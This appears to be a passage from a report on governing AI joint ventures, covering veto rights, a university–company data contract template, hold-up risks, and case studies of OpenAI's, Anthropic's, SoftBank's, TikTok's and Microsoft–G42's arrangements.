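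*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives two precedents for letting one objection stop everything. A "no-go" from any station holds a rocket launch, and any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it without being punished. The same protection matters in the hospital example. With one hazard in 100 weeks, about 94% of one partner's alarms would be false even if it was honest. Fining it for every false alarm would soon teach it to keep quiet, so the agreement should penalise only alarms raised in bad faith.

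### A contract for companies and universities

Partners can also divide decisions by type of material, which avoids a vote on each decision. In spring 2024 a university team set out to build an AI negotiator using millions of bargaining transcripts from an online marketplace. Lawyers spent months exchanging drafts about what the researchers could publish. Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, turned the resulting contract into a template.

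Under the template, the university owns and publishes everything that wasn't produced by training on the company's data, including model designs, training code and benchmarks. The company owns any weights trained on its data and keeps them on its own computers. The researchers may use those weights to evaluate the model and publish the results, but they may not sell or distribute the model. Before publication, the company gets 30 days to check for confidential data, and it can ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the work contains something it could patent. It can't suppress a paper by claiming the science is confidential.

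This rule allows release by default, with a short deadline and narrow grounds for objecting. Bergemann and colleagues credit the result to having scientists in the negotiation. An early draft would have given the company every method and piece of software from the project, and they argue that lawyers alone couldn't have judged which of these contained the company's data.

The evidence is a single contract, so it can't show that the template speeds up negotiations elsewhere. The dividing line also depends on whose data a file contains, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the file is. The university might have to publish training code that helps build a tool for fraud, while the company could keep a harmless model private. The company alone decides how to deploy the trained model. The template is more useful for monitoring, because outside researchers can publish a model's faults even though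 the company owns it.

### Withheld supplies, hold-up and enforcement

A parent company can block a decision made by a joint venture's board. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can leave the service off even after the independent director orders a restart. If the weights are on the hospital group's computers, the hospital group can keep using a model that the developer has suspended. Either parent could also recall staff it has lent to the venture or slow the supply of computing power. Clifford Chance warns that losing a key licence can quickly cripple an AI venture. The partners can prepare for this with an automatic licence, an option to buy the core technology or a period in which the departing partner must keep supplying it. A neutral hosting company that runs only approved versions would deal with both the refusal to restart and the unauthorised use, though the partners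 would pay a fee and lose some speed.

Vetoes also create a risk of hold-up. Suppose a month's delay to a release costs the developer 4 and the hospital group 1. The hospital group could raise a safety objection it didn't believe and ask for 3 to withdraw it. If an independent director had to rule on every objection within two weeks, the delay would cost the developer at most 2, so it wouldn't pay more than that. It can still be hard to tell a fake objection from a sincere one, especially when tests are unreliable. Keystone Law points out that reserved matters can unintentionally give hold-up power to shareholders with very small stakes.

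Two parent companies that both profit from weaker safeguards can agree to drop them, much as Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated away their AGI clause without the public taking part. The Delaware Code offers a partial remedy by allowing an LLC agreement to require a third party's approval for amendments. The partners could give that right to a patients' organisation or a safety foundation. The agreement can also set specific penalties for an owner that breaks it.

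An outsider's right to approve amendments doesn't help if the parents ignore the agreement without amending it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators can currently examine a developer's work and warn about it, but can't stop anything. They suggest that a contract could give an outsider that power. The outsider would need its own access to the incident reports, the right to enforce the agreement in court, funding that didn't depend on the parents' discretion and a working way to switch off the assistant. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as unproven until someone has used or tested it, so the partners should have the outsider switch off the assistant in a drill before the first hospital relies on it.

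## AI joint ventures formed in 2025 and 2026

The best-known AI joint ventures have published far less about their rules than the hospital example requires. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced one with private equity firms in May 2026. Both ventures send engineers into companies to build AI systems around each company's work. OpenAI also owns half of SB OAI Japan, which it set up with SoftBank in November 2025. The US TikTok venture, formed in January 2026, is meant instead to settle who controls an AI system, the algorithm that chooses what each TikTok user sees.

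| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic | SB OAI Japan | TikTok USDS Joint Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | OpenAI has a majority, 19 partners the rest | Anthropic and at least eight investors, shares undisclosed | OpenAI 50%, two SoftBank companies 50% | Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX 15% each, ByteDance 19.9%, others 35.1% |
| Board | OpenAI controls the company, seats undisclosed | One Blackstone executive, other seats undisclosed | Undisclosed | Seven named directors, mostly American |
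| Model supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic first, rivals where necessary | OpenAI | ByteDance, under licence |
| Choice of customers | Formal right undisclosed | Formal right undisclosed | Japan only, otherwise undisclosed | Open to the public |
| Monitoring | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but Anthropic's engineers work on projects | Undisclosed | The venture, with Oracle and outside certifiers |
| How a partner leaves | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

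### Selling engineers along with the model

Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Fortune (2026), so a developer that only sells access to a model misses most of that spending. Many mid-sized businesses also lack the staff to turn a model into a working tool.

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. TPG, a private equity firm, leads the 19 partners, 15 of which OpenAI named. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, so that the new company would have staff from the start.

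The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) valued the company at $10 billion, while Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) valued it at $14 billion. The two figures may be the company's value before and after the partners invested. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include either figure.

The Next Web also reported that investors are guaranteed 17.5% a year for five years, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. If the return compounds, $4 billion would have to grow to about $9 billion. If OpenAI stands behind the guarantee, the investors are much like lenders, and OpenAI keeps any profit above that return and covers any shortfall. OpenAI would owe the same amount even if a delay for safety testing slowed the joint venture's sales.

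Because OpenAI controls the company, its partners probably can't overrule it on which model to install or which uses to forbid. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they can veto any decisions. An advantage of this structure is that the engineers who build a customer's system ultimately answer to OpenAI, which writes the usage policy. The disadvantage is that a partner with a different view of the risks probably can't stop a release.

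Anthropic announced its venture a week earlier in *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026). Goldman Sachs is also a founding partner. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) put the venture's size at $1.5 billion. According to JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026), each of the three lead partners is contributing about $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. If Anthropic is one of the three and ownership is proportional to investment, it holds about 20% and can't outvote the others. But it may have received extra shares for its technology, and the partners haven't published the ownership split.

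The venture took the name Ode with Anthropic in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describes it as a standalone company run by the two founders of Fractional AI, an engineering firm acquired in May. Rodney Zemmel, who runs Blackstone's operating team, sits on Ode's board, according to Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic*.

Anthropic's announcement gives the example of a group of doctors' practices, where Ode's engineers would work with clinicians to build tools for writing notes, assigning billing codes and requesting insurers' approval for treatment. Anthropic's own engineers would work alongside them, so Anthropic could see how doctors use Claude day to day, which it can't do when a clinic buys the model through AWS. The engineers might also notice errors like the misread doses at Duke. But the partners haven't said whether these engineers may report problems to Anthropic's safety staff, or whether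 a clinic could forbid this.

Ode also doesn't always use Claude. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes Ode's approach as "Claude-first", with rivals' models where Claude can't be used. That could simply be because a customer already has a contract with Google. But if Anthropic's usage policy ruled out a project, Ode could in principle build it on another developer's model, and a company that Anthropic partly owns would then be selling to a customer that Anthropic had refused.

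Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement includes a term on safeguards, usage policy, monitoring or exit. The ventures' customers presumably have to follow the model supplier's usage policy, like any other business that uses the model. The private contracts may include such terms.

The ventures have grown since launch. Ode, which launched in July, made its first acquisition in August when it bought the consultancy Casper Studios, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*. But private equity firms and AI developers are still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

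Payment for results could affect safety. If a clinic paid Ode for each hour its doctors saved, Ode's engineers would have a reason to drop the doctor's check of the draft. The contract would reward only the work that is easy to measure, a concern Holmstrom and Milgrom raised about other contracts.

### Investors on both sides of the sale

The investors own many of the businesses that the ventures hope to serve. OpenAI says its partners sponsor more than 2,000 companies, and The Next Web called those companies a captive distribution channel. Anthropic and its partners said in a joint press release that Ode's first customers would include the investors' own companies. But private equity firms also own software companies, and a custom AI system can replace the software they sell.

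Suppose a private equity firm owns both an insurer and the software company that supplies its claims system. The insurer pays 5 a year for the system, which costs the software company 1 to provide. An AI venture, in which the firm has a 20% stake, would sell a replacement for 2, at a profit of 1. If the insurer switches, it saves 3, the software company loses 4 in profit and the firm earns 0.2 from the venture, so the firm is 0.8 worse off.

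The firm might still want the sale if it expects to lose the business anyway. If the insurer bought the same replacement from a rival, the firm would be 1 worse off. Letting its own venture make the sale is therefore better for the firm only if the chance of a rival making it is above 80%. If the software company's customer is unrelated to the firm, the firm gets none of the customer's saving, and the threshold rises to 95%.

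These numbers also show why private equity firms invest despite the conflict. A firm gains 3.2 from the switch if it doesn't own the insurer's software supplier, so a firm that owns many businesses and few software companies should gain overall. A firm that specialises in software has much more to lose, and might try to steer the venture away from its own software companies' customers.

The power to choose customers therefore matters to investors as well as to the developer. Investors would find it hard to steer the Deployment Company because OpenAI controls it. Ode's investors may have more influence, but the partners haven't disclosed who decides which projects it accepts. The evidence so far covers the parties' incentives but not their conduct.

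Private equity firms that specialize in software can also put AI into the companies they own before competitors replace those companies. The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Hg, a London private equity group, plan an independent company focused on the software sector, with offices in London and Berlin. Hg would gain from the technology that threatens its software companies if those companies adapt quickly enough.

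The consulting firms Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey face a similar conflict because they invested in OpenAI's venture, which competes with them for work. Axios's generous explanation for their investment was that they will learn about OpenAI's plans and pass the knowledge on to clients. Its cynical explanation was that they are paying for "their own disintermediation", meaning that OpenAI will cut them out. Goldman Sachs is a founding partner in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's ventures, so each developer has a reason to limit what it tells its own investors.

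Common ownership has mixed effects on safety. A doctors' practice whose owner invested in Ode may find it hard to reject Ode's tool or switch suppliers, which removes one check on poor work. But the owner would also lose money if the tool caused lawsuits or drove patients away, so it has more reason to care about errors than an investor who owns only a stake in Ode. It would not bear the harm to patients, however.

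### SB OAI Japan

OpenAI owns 50% of SB OAI Japan. The other half belongs to a holding company owned 51% by SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms business, and 49% by SoftBank Group Corp., according to SoftBank (2025). The venture sells Crystal intelligence, a package of OpenAI products and installation services, only in Japan. If voting rights match ownership, either side can block a decision, but the partners haven't published their rules on deadlock or exit. OpenAI could hold back a new model without a vote if its licence to the venture allows that.

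SoftBank's spending and investment give it influence over OpenAI. SoftBank Group (2025) planned to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its own companies. Its committed investment in OpenAI will total $64.6 billion by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *SoftBank launches cybersecurity product based on OpenAI models*. SoftBank Corp. is also an investor in the Deployment Company. SoftBank could press OpenAI for faster releases or more caution without using a formal right in the Japanese venture, much as Microsoft did when it was OpenAI's most likely source of funding.

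SoftBank Corp. agreed to use Crystal intelligence itself before other customers did. By February 2026 the company was testing OpenAI's Frontier platform, which the product now uses. SoftBank (2026) said the venture's engineers would help each customer with "security and governance design", from planning through daily operation. This is the closest thing to a published safety term in the three ventures that sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it is a service to customers and doesn't commit either owner to any test or limit. Trying the product at SoftBank first may catch faults, but SoftBank has billions of dollars at stake, which gives it a reason to call the trial a success.

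In June 2026 SoftBank announced that the venture would sell Patching as a Service, which uses OpenAI's models to defend customers against AI-assisted cyberattacks. About 50 people were working on it, and SoftBank planned to increase that to about 1,000. A model that is good at finding weaknesses to repair could also help an attacker find them, so it matters more which customers and staff have access to this service than to an office assistant. The partners have not published the rules for deciding which customers and staff get access.

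The launch came days after the US government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its top models. A similar order to OpenAI could leave a Japanese company without the model its product depends on, even though its shareholders had done nothing wrong and Japanese investors held half of its votes.

### Who controls TikTok's algorithm

A 2024 US law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business or face a ban, because lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could influence its managers. The resulting venture runs the app for about 200 million Americans. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that ByteDance licenses the recommendation algorithm to the venture. In AI partnership terms, ByteDance is the developer and the venture is the co-deployer.

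Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, describes in unusual detail who controls what. The venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on US users' data and has the final decision on content moderation. Oracle stores the data and the algorithm in its US cloud and helps the venture review the source code. Outside experts audit and certify the privacy and cybersecurity programme. TikTok's global business keeps advertising, e-commerce and marketing, and makes the US app work with the rest of TikTok.

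This division resembles the one Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, in which different agents do the easily measured work and the hard-to-measure work. The business that earns advertising money doesn't decide what moderators remove. But the separation is incomplete because, according to the announcement, the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, is also responsible for TikTok's growth in the United States.

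Retraining gives the venture real but limited control over the algorithm. It changes what the algorithm has learned about users, but not necessarily the goal its designers chose. If ByteDance's code rewards videos that keep people watching, an algorithm retrained on American data will find the videos that keep Americans watching. To change the goal, the venture's engineers would need to understand the code and have the right to alter it. The announcement covers review and updating, but not how much of the design the licence lets the venture change or what happens if ByteDance ends the licence.

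ByteDance's 19.9% stake gives it little voting power, and only one of the seven directors, TikTok's chief executive Shou Chew, runs a ByteDance business. But affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold nearly a third of the venture, according to an internal memo that Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a month before the deal closed. Together with ByteDance's own stake, that is about half of the venture. These investors would lose money if a strict decision by the venture damaged ByteDance, although that doesn't give the Chinese government any power over them.

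Oracle's position is also awkward because it audits the venture's compliance with the national security terms while owning 15% of the venture, holding a board seat and supplying its cloud service. If Oracle reported a breach, it would bear 15% of any resulting loss to the venture and might lose business as a supplier, whereas an auditor with no stake would face neither risk. Oracle does know the systems well, and an independent director, Raul Fernandez, chairs the security committee, which gives the board some check on Oracle.

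Fortune (2026) noted that the venture largely follows Project Texas, a 2023 proposal in which ByteDance offered to store US data domestically, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. The main change is in ownership, though ByteDance still earns meaningful revenue from the US business.

In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal employees could use TikTok on government devices again. It told President Trump that ByteDance's remaining stake "makes no practical difference" (Shepardson, 2026, *DOJ Says Federal Employees Can Download TikTok on Government Devices*). The administration that reached this conclusion had also brokered the deal. ByteDance is still connected to the app through the licence and the commercial operations, which probably matter more than the stake.

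ByteDance has disclosed few details of the deal, according to AsiaOne's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, so outsiders have been able to verify little about it. A House committee scheduled a hearing for 15 September with Will Farrell, the venture's chief security officer. It would be the first public testimony to the House by a TikTok US executive since the deal.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

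In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The deal gave Microsoft a minority stake and was not a joint venture, but it included explicit terms on monitoring. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure. The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement that the US and Emirati governments supported. American officials had worried that advanced technology could reach China through G42.

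Microsoft described parts of the agreement at the time, including checks on who was using the technology, but didn't publish the text. Smith also said that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of relying on Emirati courts. Running the applications on Azure gives Microsoft a way to detect a breach.

Microsoft got these rules by contract because, as a minority investor with one board seat, it couldn't have imposed them by voting. The weakness is that Microsoft monitors a paying customer and might hesitate to report a breach that put its investment at risk. The US government also has some power, because exporting the most advanced AI chips to the Emirates requires a US licence.

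### Shared decisions and supplier control

Only the TikTok venture has published terms that give a board representing several owners control over important decisions about the AI system. The G42 agreement adds monitoring and penalties, but Microsoft still decides what to supply. The published terms of the Deployment Company, Ode and SB OAI Japan let the model's supplier set limits on use. Private contracts could give the partners more control, particularly in SB OAI Japan, where ownership is equal.

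In both the TikTok and G42 cases, a government insisted on safeguards and could block the business if it didn't get them. No outside party had that power over the private equity ventures. Their founders' agreements mainly covered raising money, hiring engineers and finding customers, and a safety veto would have given one investor a way to delay the others.

There is a reasonable case for leaving safeguards to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose engineers know the models better than TPG or Blackstone does. But both developers earn money from the ventures' sales, so their partners would need a way to find out when commercial pressure had weakened a safeguard.

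The investors could ask for incident reports without having a veto. A single doctors' practice has little bargaining power with Anthropic, while Blackstone has a seat on Ode's board and owns many potential customers. Blackstone could require the reports before recommending Ode to the companies it owns, and compare errors across them. OpenAI's partners could do the same for more than 2,000 businesses. The comparison might show that a fault that looked like one clinic's mistake affects fifty clinics.
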